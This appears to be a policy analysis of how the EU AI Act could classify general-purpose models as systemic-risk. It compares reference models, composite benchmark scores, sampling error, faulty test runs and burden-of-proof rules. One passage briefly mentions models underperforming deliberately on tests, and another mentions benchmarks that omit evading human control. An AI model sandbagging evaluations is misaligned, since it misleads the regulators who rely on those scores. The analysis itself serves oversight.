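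The choice of reference model also affects how often the two thresholds disagree. With Claude 3 Opus as the reference, Llama 3.1 405B would qualify under both, and the thresholds would disagree only on the other two models. With o1-preview, all three would fall below the capability threshold, and the thresholds would disagree only on Llama. GPT-4o and the Claude models cannot be compared this way because their developers have not published the necessary figures.

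### The best model of a year ago

A regulator can also choose the reference model by a rule rather than by judgement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, needs a definition of a frontier model to determine which companies are eligible to join. Its *Our mission* page defines one as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", so the best of those older models automatically becomes the reference. The Forum deliberately made this definition broader than the current state of the art to bring in more participants.

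Under such a rule, each of the three references above would have taken effect a year after its release. Claude 3 Opus would have become the reference in March 2025, with 14 of the models in the JRC table counting as frontier models. GPT-4o would have replaced it in May 2025, leaving nine, and o1-preview would have replaced GPT-4o in September 2025, leaving two. Models released in the meantime would have added to these numbers. The threshold moves in jumps, and the size of each jump depends on how far ahead the new reference model was when it came out a year earlier.

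*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition to decide which developers should undergo independent audits. It covers models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. Including systems accounts for the software and tools around a model, which can make it considerably more capable. This definition considers only general capability, while the Forum's also allows comparison on tests for high-risk capabilities.

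A time lag spares the regulator from defending its choice of a particular company's model, but it has other weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues point out that very few systems would be in scope if progress slowed, because the best model of a year ago would be almost as good as the best today, and that many more would be in scope if progress sped up. In a long slowdown, too many systems would probably be in scope, because competitors would have time to catch up. The Forum's wording also leaves room for dispute about what counts as "widely deployed". For example, the lag for o1-preview could be counted from the release of the preview or of the finished o1.

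### The best open-weight model

In January 2025, the US government adopted an export rule that used the most powerful open-weight model as its reference. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted any that were less powerful than the reference model. The Bureau reasoned that a hostile government would have no reason to steal a closed model if it could download a better one for free.

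The exemption used benchmarks to adjust a compute threshold. It covered models trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". As open-weight models improved, the compute threshold for closed ones would have risen. But the compute needed to reach a given capability varies widely between developers, as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B show, so two agencies could have reached very different figures. The rule left the assessment to the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Exporters could classify their own models or ask the Bureau to classify them.

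The exemption was never tested in practice. The law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Department of Commerce announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and told officials not to enforce it.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best open-weight model in the JRC table, with a score of 1.83. Using it as the reference would leave five models at or above the threshold and put Claude 3.5 Sonnet just below, at 1.78. DeepSeek-R1 would probably have set a higher threshold if it had been tested properly.

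The argument for using an open model as the reference applies to theft and export, because a closed model is less worth protecting when a stronger one is freely available. It is less convincing for the EU's other duties, such as reporting serious incidents, because a closed model with millions of users can cause harm even if a stronger open one exists. The EU's Code of Practice uses the same idea narrowly, exempting a model from the Code's security measures against theft if at least one downloadable model is more capable.

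### Human performance

Human performance is a more stable reference than an AI model because people do not improve from year to year as models do, and a company can withdraw a model. Burden and colleagues prefer human performance for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. They considered using a single AI model, tested repeatedly, as the baseline, but thought it would represent general-purpose intelligence less well than a human population and would probably classify models less accurately.

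But good human data are hard to find. Many benchmarks report no human results or only an overall average, and some developers tested experts while others tested ordinary volunteers. Burden and colleagues suggest recruiting people online to answer a few hundred questions in each domain, which would be enough for the easier levels. Existing results can also mislead. GPQA-diamond includes only questions that the experts who checked them answered correctly, so a regulator would need to test new experts to find a fair human level.

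The objection to using a single AI model as the baseline is weaker for high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines them by comparison with other models. A human baseline could still be useful for a particular danger. For example, a regulator might want to know whether a model can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure as well as a trained biologist can, regardless of how other models do.

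### One benchmark at a time

The Code of Practice also has a "safe reference model", which serves a different purpose from the JRC study's reference model. The safe reference model is one the provider has already assessed, and the provider compares a new model in the systemic-risk class against it to show that the new one is no more dangerous. The new model stays in the class, but the provider can skip some of the work, such as hiring independent evaluators.

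The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers systemic risk, requires a safe reference model to have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or to have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The chapter treats this condition as met for a provider's own models, but a company would rarely know enough about a competitor's closed model. There must also be no other good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

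The new model then must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant benchmark, including tests of general capability and of the specific risk. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. In such comparisons, "model" means a single version, which avoids the ambiguity about GPT-4o in the JRC table. If the reference model later loses its safe status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

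Comparing a model with the reference model test by test requires no composite score, so a weakness in one area cannot hide a strength in another. Of the 24 models in the JRC table with lower composite scores than GPT-4o, 17 score no higher than it on any of the four tests, and seven beat it on at least one. Claude 3 Opus does so by a single question on GPQA-diamond and Llama 3 8B by a tenth of a percentage point on MATH level 5, margins a provider could fairly call negligible. Mistral Large is eight points ahead on MATH level 5 and would fail the comparison.

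The same check shows that the weights in the composite score can affect only 11 models' positions relative to GPT-4o, because these models do better than it on some tests and worse on others. Four models (o3-mini, o1-preview, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) beat GPT-4o on all four tests, and 17 never beat it, so these 21 would rank the same relative to it under any positive weights.

A regulator setting a threshold for whether legal duties apply needs a composite score or some other way to classify those 11 models, because comparing one benchmark at a time would leave them unclassified. The Code doesn't need a composite score because it only has to identify the clear cases, and a provider whose model is not clearly safer does the full assessment. The Code also requires providers to allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in what they know about the reference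 model. The JRC formula has no such margin, and it puts GPT-4o and Mistral Large on opposite sides of the threshold because of a difference of 0.05.

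## How sure can a regulator be about a model near the threshold?

Four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would have put Mistral Large above the threshold set by GPT-4o, since each question is worth 3.27 / 198, or about 0.017, on the composite scale. To defend a decision that close, a regulator has to know how much the scores would change if someone repeated the tests with other questions, on another day or with different software.

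### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues altered the data in their table in several ways and checked how much the ranking of the 33 models changed. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If C pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in the opposite order, then

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so each tau corresponds to a number of pairs that changed order.

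| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swapped, out of 528 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every score, standard deviation 0.025 | 0.97 | 9 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.91 | 23 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | probably 0.82 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 | 18 to 23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 | 31 to 53 |

The study gives two values for the strongest noise, 0.7208 and 0.8182. If there are no ties, 0.8182 corresponds to exactly 48 swapped pairs, while 0.7208 doesn't correspond to a whole number of pairs, so 0.8182 is probably correct. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the order more than removing any other single benchmark.

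The researchers also removed models at random, 100 times for each number removed, and averaged the results. Tau was 0.999 with one model removed, 0.993 with 10 and 0.978 with 20. It was still 0.81 with 30 removed, which left three models in the table.

Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust" for practical purposes, although they call their analysis preliminary and say a more rigorous one is necessary. Their conclusion is fair for sorting strong models from weak ones but much less secure for setting a threshold, because most of the 528 pairs are of models too far apart for an ordinary error to reverse their order. Only the 32 pairs that include GPT-4o determine which models qualify. If GPT-4o and Mistral Large swapped places and nothing else changed, tau would still be 0.996, but Mistral Large would have crossed the threshold.

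Removing a benchmark can change which models score above GPT-4o. If the other three weights stay the same, dropping MMLU-Pro puts Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini above GPT-4o, and dropping MATH level 5 puts Qwen2.5-72B below it.

Repairing a benchmark can also shift scores while hardly changing the ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found problems in 28. They tested 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, yet accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points in some cases, one agent climbed three places, and the two weakest agents lost accuracy. If a regulator compared new models' scores on the repaired version with the reference model's score on the original, many of the new models would seem to have gained on the reference without being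 more capable.

### The error from a limited number of questions

GPT-4o answered 87 of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions correctly. With 198 other questions of the same kind, it would probably have got a slightly different number right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions its developers could have written. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured score and the score on that whole imaginary collection. For a fraction p of correct answers on n questions, it is

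√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond, the standard error is √(0.439 × 0.561 / 198), or about 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying it by the benchmark's weight of 3.27 gives 0.115 on the composite scale. The same calculation works for the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o's score | Standard error (points) | Error on the composite scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 73.5% | 0.4 | 0.010 |
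| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 43.9% | 3.5 | 0.115 |
| MATH level 5 | 1,324 | 47.6% | 1.4 | 0.032 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90.2% | 2.3 | 0.046 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 0.13. GPQA-diamond accounts for 80% of the squared error because it has few questions and the largest weight.

Mistral Large (0.94) and Qwen2.5-72B (1.11) are both within one standard error (0.13) of GPT-4o (0.99). GPT-4o's 95% range, about two standard errors each way, runs from 0.74 to 1.25 and also includes GPT-4o mini (0.80).

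In their noise test, Hobbhahn and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 to all four benchmarks, which adds an error of about 0.13 to the composite score. They describe this noise as large, but the resulting error is the same as GPT-4o's ordinary sampling error. With that much noise on both models, Mistral Large would overtake GPT-4o in roughly 39% of draws.

The early cut-offs are even more vulnerable to sampling error, because each depends on a single benchmark. GPT-4o, the reference model, scores 43.9% on GPQA-diamond, only 1.1 standard errors above the illustrative cut-off of 40%. If that score is its true level, it would be screened out about 13% of the time on a fresh set of questions.

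The agentic benchmarks that the worked example omits would add more error. The standard error is 7 percentage points for a model that solves half of the 50 tasks in the reduced SWE-bench, and almost 11 for one that succeeds in half of the 22 competitions in the lite MLE-bench. The true error on SWE-bench may be larger, because its tasks come from only 12 software projects, and a model that solves one task in a project may be more likely to solve the others. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

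A future basket might also use an AI model to grade open-ended answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small in two such applications because they did not account for variation from the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions.

### These exact questions, or questions like them?

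The figure of 0.13 assumes that the regulator cares about questions beyond those in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a benchmark ("benchmark accuracy") from performance on the wider population of similar questions ("generalized accuracy"). On GPQA-diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*.

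If the law defined capability as a score on these 198 questions, the choice of questions would cause no error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this case to a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to know those answers. The AI Act refers to capabilities without mentioning particular questions, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret their score as general capability, so generalized accuracy seems the better fit. A regulator could still choose the narrower definition for the sake of certainty.

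A model picks its words partly at random, so its score varies between runs even when the questions are fixed. Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results still varied between runs, and Miller warns that a lower temperature can change the average score and make the error from the choice of questions larger.

How much each source of error contributes depends on the model and the test. In an example of Miller's, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two thirds of the squared error in a single run then comes from run-to-run variation and one third from the choice of questions. If GPT-4o's errors divided in the same way, its composite score would have these standard errors:

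| Runs of each benchmark | Similar questions count | Only these questions count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The single-run row fits the published table, because every GPQA-diamond score in it equals a whole number of correct answers out of 198, apart from the two identical values that the study seems to have filled in. If the scores were averages of three runs, which the study recommends for real use, some would almost certainly equal a fractional number of correct answers.

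### When the test run itself fails

A bad test set-up can cause a much larger error than sampling. DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66 on the composite scale because it ran out of tokens before answering. Its GPQA-diamond score in the table is 7.1%, while Epoch AI measured 71.7% and DeepSeek reported 71.5%. Correcting this score would raise the composite by 2.1, about 16 times the sampling error at the threshold. If R1 also matched DeepSeek-V3 on the other three tests, it would score about 2.35 and rank fourth in the table instead of 31st.

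Other rows look wrong too. Llama 2 13B has zero on three benchmarks and a filled-in value on the fourth. Llama 2 7B has 8% on MMLU-Pro but 73% on MATH level 5, which would make this small model from 2023 slightly better at competition mathematics than o1-preview. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, got 80.5% on HumanEval and less than 3% on every other benchmark. Formatting may explain some of the low scores. Epoch AI has seen models score 13–15% on GPQA-diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not give their answers in the required form.

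The faulty rows also helped set the weights for every other model. Without the four models that scored below 25% on HumanEval, that benchmark's spread falls from 0.235 to 0.098. Qwen2.5-72B's lead over GPT-4o almost disappears when the whole formula is recalculated without the five models that scored below the guessing level on MMLU-Pro or GPQA-diamond. Gemma 2 9B's HumanEval score of 22% is also suspiciously far below the larger Gemma 2 model's 71%. If Gemma 2 9B is left out as well, HumanEval has the largest weight of the four benchmarks instead of the smallest. Qwen2.5-72B then falls below GPT-4o and no longer qualifies, even though neither model's benchmark results have changed. The study's random removals were unlikely to reveal this, since they rarely took out these rows together and the researchers reported only averages.

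Hobbhahn and colleagues call the data table a proof of concept with "many known failures". They say it may contain others they have not found, and that a real implementation would have to be much more rigorous. The failures are therefore a strong reason not to use the published weights in law, but only a weak reason to reject the method.

Less obvious differences in test set-up also affect scores. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributes the gap to test settings. A difference of ten percentage points on that benchmark changes the composite score by 0.33. Epoch AI also found that some companies hosting open models returned empty answers or cut answers off below the advertised token limit.

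Agentic tests are even more sensitive to test conditions. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, moved GPT-5's result by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Buchanan and colleagues found a 20-point gap between two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, which disappeared when they extended the time limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point difference for the same model between the tightest and most generous allowances of memory and processing power. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the test conditions match.

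Misclassifying Mistral Large would be unfair to its developer but would hardly affect safety, because the model is about as capable as GPT-4o. Accepting DeepSeek-R1's result, however, would have exempted one of the most capable models in the table. A regulator should therefore look for failed runs before it spends money on greater precision. It could reject any score below what random guessing would give, read a sample of the answers for signs of truncation, and compare each result with published ones. For the leading models of eight developers, Epoch AI found no significant difference between published GPQA-diamond scores and its own, so a large discrepancy is a good reason to repeat a test. These checks take staff time, and they catch accidents more reliably than deliberate underperformance.

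### Repeated runs and paired comparison

Repeating a test reduces run-to-run variation, and Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-diamond and eight times on MATH level 5. Repeated runs cost little for short questions but a lot for long agentic tasks. They also cannot remove the error that comes from GPQA-diamond having only 198 questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), an analysis of 16 models on 99 programming problems with five runs each, found that if generating answers were the only cost, testers would do best to run each problem once and spend the rest of the budget on more problems. But writing and checking new problems is the main expense. A regulator would need about 50 times as many questions to make the 0.05 gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large statistically significant through extra questions alone. For GPQA-diamond, that is nearly 10,000 questions, and the full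 GPQA set has only 448.

A regulator can measure the difference between two models more precisely, without adding questions, by comparing their answers question by question instead of comparing their overall scores. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both models' scores, so much of the error from the choice of questions cancels out in this paired comparison. If each model's score has a standard error of 0.13 and the regulator ignores the pairing, the difference has a standard error of √2 × 0.13, or 0.18. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as that of a single model's score, which here is 0.13.

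Pairing and repetition work best together. Once pairing has cancelled much of the effect of difficult questions, run-to-run variation is usually the larger part of what remains, and averaging reduces it. Wang calculates how far apart two typical models must be on HumanEval for the difference to be significant at the 5% level:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one run | 11 points |
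| Separate scores, many runs | 8 points |
| Paired answers, one run | 8 points |
| Paired answers, many runs | 2–4 points |

If the error of a difference between composite scores shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to between 0.03 and 0.06. That might be enough to distinguish Qwen2.5-72B from GPT-4o, but Mistral Large's gap of 0.05 would be just short of significance even with an error of 0.03. The method also requires the regulator to store the reference model's answer to every question, including the repeats, and to collect the same records from each provider.

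### A grey zone and a burden of proof

Some models will be so close to the threshold that the regulator cannot tell which side they are on, however carefully it tests them. Engineers face the same problem when a part measures almost exactly its maximum permitted size. A guide by ISO/IEC (2012) explains how an inspector can choose acceptance limits that balance the "consumer's risk" of accepting a bad item against the "producer's risk" of rejecting a good one. With a capability threshold, the public bears the risk that a sufficiently capable model is wrongly exempted from the duties, and the provider bears the risk of having to meet them unnecessarily.

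One solution is a grey zone around the threshold. With a paired error of 0.13, a zone of two standard errors each way would run from about 0.74 to 1.25. Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini would fall inside it and go on to a further review, while the regulator could classify the other 29 models immediately. *Statistical methods*, an ISO guideline on checking conformity with requirements, describes a similar two-stage procedure in which a second test reduces the risk of a wrong decision.

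The review could include more runs, unpublished questions or evidence of what people have managed to do with the model. The regulator should combine the new results with the old ones, because a provider that could replace a high score with a lower one would get a second chance to fall below the threshold by luck. The regulator also has to decide whether the extra duties apply during the review.

If the review is inconclusive, the regulator needs a rule about who bears the burden of proof. With the usual 95% confidence and the same error of 0.13, requiring the regulator to prove that a model is above the threshold raises the effective threshold by 0.21, while requiring the developer to prove that it is below lowers it by the same amount.

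| Rule | Score at which a model counts | Models that count, including GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must show that the model reaches GPT-4o's level | 1.20 | 8 |
| The measured score decides | 0.99 | 9 |
| The provider must show that the model falls short of it | 0.78 | 11 |

The burden of proof also affects how carefully providers test. If the regulator has to prove that a model meets the threshold, the provider benefits from noisy results and has little reason to pay for extra runs. If the provider has to prove that its model falls short, it has a reason to test more, because each extra run reduces the error and makes it easier for a weaker model to escape the duties. This is a good argument for placing the burden on the provider, which also has the best access to the model. Doing so would resemble the Act's existing compute presumption. The drawback is that a small company might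 accept the duties because it could not afford the testing.

The regulator has to choose how much confidence to require, because statistics cannot settle it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which examines the Act's separate accuracy rules for high-risk systems, treats the share of the uncertainty range that must clear a threshold as a normative choice. In the JRC table, a provider could show with 90% confidence that GPT-4o mini falls outside the group, but not with 95%. The regulator therefore has to publish the confidence level along with the reference model, before it sees any provider's results.

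## What does EU law require, and who may set the reference model?

Under the AI Act, the choice of a reference model belongs to the European Commission. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models. The AI Office does the work within the Commission, and national regulators cannot classify a model themselves. But the Commission can't choose freely, because the Act defines which models the systemic-risk class is for, the European Parliament and the Council can block a new threshold, and the EU courts can annul it.

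### Where a benchmark score could have legal effect

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets the rules for classifying general-purpose AI models as having systemic risk, and Article 52 governs how providers notify the Commission and contest the classification. A composite score could matter at four points, two of which would need a delegated act, by which the Commission amends or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law.

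| Provision | What it does | Possible use of a composite score | Delegated act needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 51(1)(a) | covers models with high-impact capabilities | official test of those capabilities | yes, in practice |
| Article 51(2) | presumes such capabilities above 10^25 FLOP | second presumption beside compute | yes |
| Article 51(1)(b), Annex XIII | lets the Commission designate a model | one criterion among several | no |
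| Article 52(2) | lets a provider contest the presumption | evidence that the model falls short | no |

Article 51(1)(a) has no compute condition, so a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the class regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But the European Commission says on its 2026 questions-and-answers page that it does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the extra duties unless it has designated their model. The provider of a new model like DeepSeek-V3, which scored well above GPT-4o and was trained with an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would therefore have no extra duties at first.

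According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), until a delegated act changes the thresholds or adds benchmarks, a provider has to notify the Commission only when its model crosses the compute threshold, or when it modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities and crosses the separate compute threshold for modifications. The JRC's expert pool contributed to the guidelines, which contain no composite score.

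Designation is the only way to bring a capable model that used little training compute under the systemic-risk rules. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Holistic AI's *Annex XIII* reproduces the seven criteria the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, benchmarks and other evaluations, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end-users. The JRC basket covers only part of the benchmark criterion, which includes the number of tasks a model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

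The Commission could also designate a model much less capable than the reference model because of its impact. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another report in the JRC collection, proposes a way to measure reach, because some risks, such as those from a model's biases, matter more when many people use the model.

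Annex XIII also refers to thresholds "for each modality", meaning each type of input or output, and gives biological sequences as an example. A score based on exam questions and short programs is a poor measure of a model that generates images or designs proteins. The Commission might therefore need several reference models, each with its own basket of benchmarks.

Six months after a designation, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only for "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. The weakest model on that list would give outsiders a rough idea of where the threshold lies, though some models will be listed because of their compute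 or reach.

### Which models are the "most advanced"?

On the strictest reading of "match or exceed", a model has high-impact capabilities only if it equals the best existing model. In the JRC table, only o3-mini would qualify, and a better release would raise the threshold immediately. This reading is hard to reconcile with the wording, which refers to the most advanced "models" in the plural, and fits poorly with a presumption that covers every model above a fixed amount of compute.

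Hobbhahn and colleagues read the phrase as referring to a leading group, so a new model only has to match the group's weakest member. The European Commission is closer to this reading in its guidelines, where it asks whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced models at the time of notification and rejects a fixed level of capability. A regulator using this reading still has to decide where the group ends, because the text doesn't give a number. But the word "most" must set some limit, and a reference model that nearly every new model could match would be hard to defend.

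The definition is also unclear about breadth, because it refers to "capabilities" without specifying whether a model has to match the leaders in all of them, in most of them or overall. A composite score implies that matching them overall is enough. That seems reasonable, but a provider whose model trailed the leaders in every area except mathematics could argue that it did not "match" them.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to classifying models by comparison with the most advanced ones. They describe a "moving target problem" in which a new release can push an older model out of the class even though the older model's risks and uses have not changed. When progress stalls, it also becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced.

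The Act has no clear procedure for a model that others have overtaken. Hobbhahn and colleagues assume that some models will leave the class when the threshold rises. But the formal right to a reassessment applies to models the Commission has designated, while most models enter the class through the compute presumption. Their providers can contest the classification when they notify the Commission, but the model may well be among the best at that point. A delegated act that introduced a reference model would need to specify whether a higher threshold also applies to models already in the class.

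### Does the Commission have to show risk as well?

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, high-impact capabilities alone appear to be enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class, since a model need only meet "any" of the listed conditions. Recital 111 supports this reading, stating that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities and that a model should count as presenting such risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach.

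Hacker and colleagues disagree and consider high-impact capabilities necessary but not sufficient for a model to be classified as having systemic risk, because the Act defines that risk separately. They argue that without a separate test for systemic risk, a leading model would be classified this way even if near-perfect safeguards prevented it from causing systemic harm.

Article 52(2) gives them some support, because it lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk even though it meets the condition for notification. But the provider has to demonstrate that the risk is absent. The Commission also rejects their example of near-perfect safeguards. In its view, a model with good safeguards still presents systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing. The provider would have to show that the model is harmless without those safeguards.

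The Commission's reading seems better. If a model could leave the class because of its safeguards, its provider would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them. Under this reading, the Commission can classify a model by its capability and consider arguments about risk only if the provider raises them. It can then rely mainly on a composite score, even though the score does not measure risk.

The definition also requires the risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and this causes more trouble. Hacker and colleagues set out three interpretations:

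- The type of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would qualify if leading models gave an attacker much more useful assistance than older ones.
- The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. Ordinary text generation could then be enough, and large-scale discrimination would count.

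They would prefer a broader definition but conclude that the second interpretation fits the current law best, partly because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute. If they are right, the reference model should mark a level at which danger rises noticeably. The Commission would need evidence of this from tests of dangerous skills rather than from exam scores, for example a clear difference on those tests between models just above the threshold and models well below it.

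Under Recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The composite score probably meets this standard for capabilities. Its link to risk is much less certain, because none of its benchmarks test for hacking, dangerous biological skills or evading human control.

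Hacker and colleagues propose amending the Act to separate the definition of systemic risk from the rule that decides which providers have extra duties. Lawmakers could then limit the duties by compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size, and justify the limit as a policy choice, for example to spare small companies or concentrate enforcement. A reference model would fit well into such a law, because the Commission would not have to claim that models scoring below it pose no systemic risk.

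### Contesting the presumption with benchmark results

A provider can already use benchmarks to argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP does not belong in the class. According to the guidelines, the provider should submit the information it has about the model's actual or expected capabilities, including benchmark results or forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe other features that affect capability, such as the model's number of parameters, training data and methods, the tools it will use and the length of text it can handle.

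The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear the provider's response and give the provider access to the file. It must also give reasons for its final decision.

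Suppose the provider of a model like Llama 3.1 405B contested the presumption by comparing its model with GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B's composite score of 0.52 is 0.47 below GPT-4o's. That gap is more than three times the standard error of such a comparison (about 0.13), so it would be good evidence that the model is weaker. But the model's estimated training compute is nearly four times the threshold, which would count against the provider. The Commission would also have to decide whether GPT-4o was the right comparison.

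There is no official reference model, so each provider can choose its own and has an incentive to choose the strongest. Compared with o1-preview, the same model would be 2.27 points behind. Providers can also choose the benchmarks, so the Commission may receive two sets of evidence that it cannot easily compare. A published basket of benchmarks and a published reference model would make these cases more consistent, even without legal force.

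Providers have to estimate their training compute before the main training run begins, and they may have to notify the Commission then, before there is a model to test. This makes benchmark evidence harder to use, but providers can submit forecasts based on scaling analyses. For example, a developer could test smaller models from the same family and project the larger model's composite score. Such a forecast may be enough to show that a model will be far below the reference, but it would be weak evidence for a model near the threshold.

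The European Commission has since clarified that it may consider new information after the notification, so a provider can replace a forecast with actual results. The Commission's decision may also reflect uncertainty in the evidence and set conditions for a future reassessment. This allows for the error ranges and further testing that a borderline model would need.

The extra duties apply from when the model first meets the condition and continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, so a provider can't delay them by submitting a weak argument. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The Commission can still designate the model later, and the provider has to notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially, for instance because further training has made the model much more capable.

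A benchmark score belongs to one version of a model, but the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, even if the provider sells the versions under different names. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek-V3, so the two would probably count as one model under EU law, even though accurate tests would give them different scores. It would make sense to classify the whole model by its most capable version, since otherwise a provider could submit results from a weaker one. But the reference model has to be one exact version, or the threshold would change whenever its provider released an update.

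### What experts can settle

The JRC study mixes technical questions with policy choices. Experts can use data to answer the technical questions, but only the Commission can take responsibility for the policy choices.

| Part of the method | What experts can establish | What the Commission has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | whether a test is sound, affordable and still separates leading models | which capabilities matter under the Act |
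| Weights | how strongly each test correlates with the others | whether some skills should count for more |
| Measurement error | how large it is and how to reduce it | how much certainty to require, and from whom |
| Reference model | what each candidate can do and how it scores | which candidate marks the border |

The choice of reference model depends most on judgement. More test questions would give a better estimate of the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large, but testing cannot show which of the two should trigger extra duties. That depends on how much risk the public should bear and how much cost providers should bear, which is presumably why Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice to the authority.

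The Commission can ask an expert group for advice, and the study recommends using one to select benchmarks. But the Commission couldn't let such a group choose the reference model, because the Court of Justice has restricted the transfer of wide discretionary powers to outside bodies since *Meroni* (1958). The Commission would have to make the final choice itself and explain it.

### What a delegated act could change

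Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds in the first two paragraphs, and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators", when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Adding a composite score with a reference model seems to fit that wording. But the drafting is awkward, because the first paragraph contains no numerical threshold and the presumption in the second is based only on compute. The Commission took a broad view in early 2025, when it said that a delegated act could change the compute figure or introduce additional thresholds. A provider could still argue that a second presumption, based on benchmarks, goes further than the Act allows.

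The EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court of Justice annulled rules on sea-border patrols because they gave border guards powers, such as searching ships, that required political choices by the legislature. For AI models, the legislature has already made the basic choice to cover the most advanced ones. A delegated act can specify how to identify them. It probably could not use a fixed level of danger instead of comparing models, or set the threshold so low that ordinary models had to meet the extra duties.

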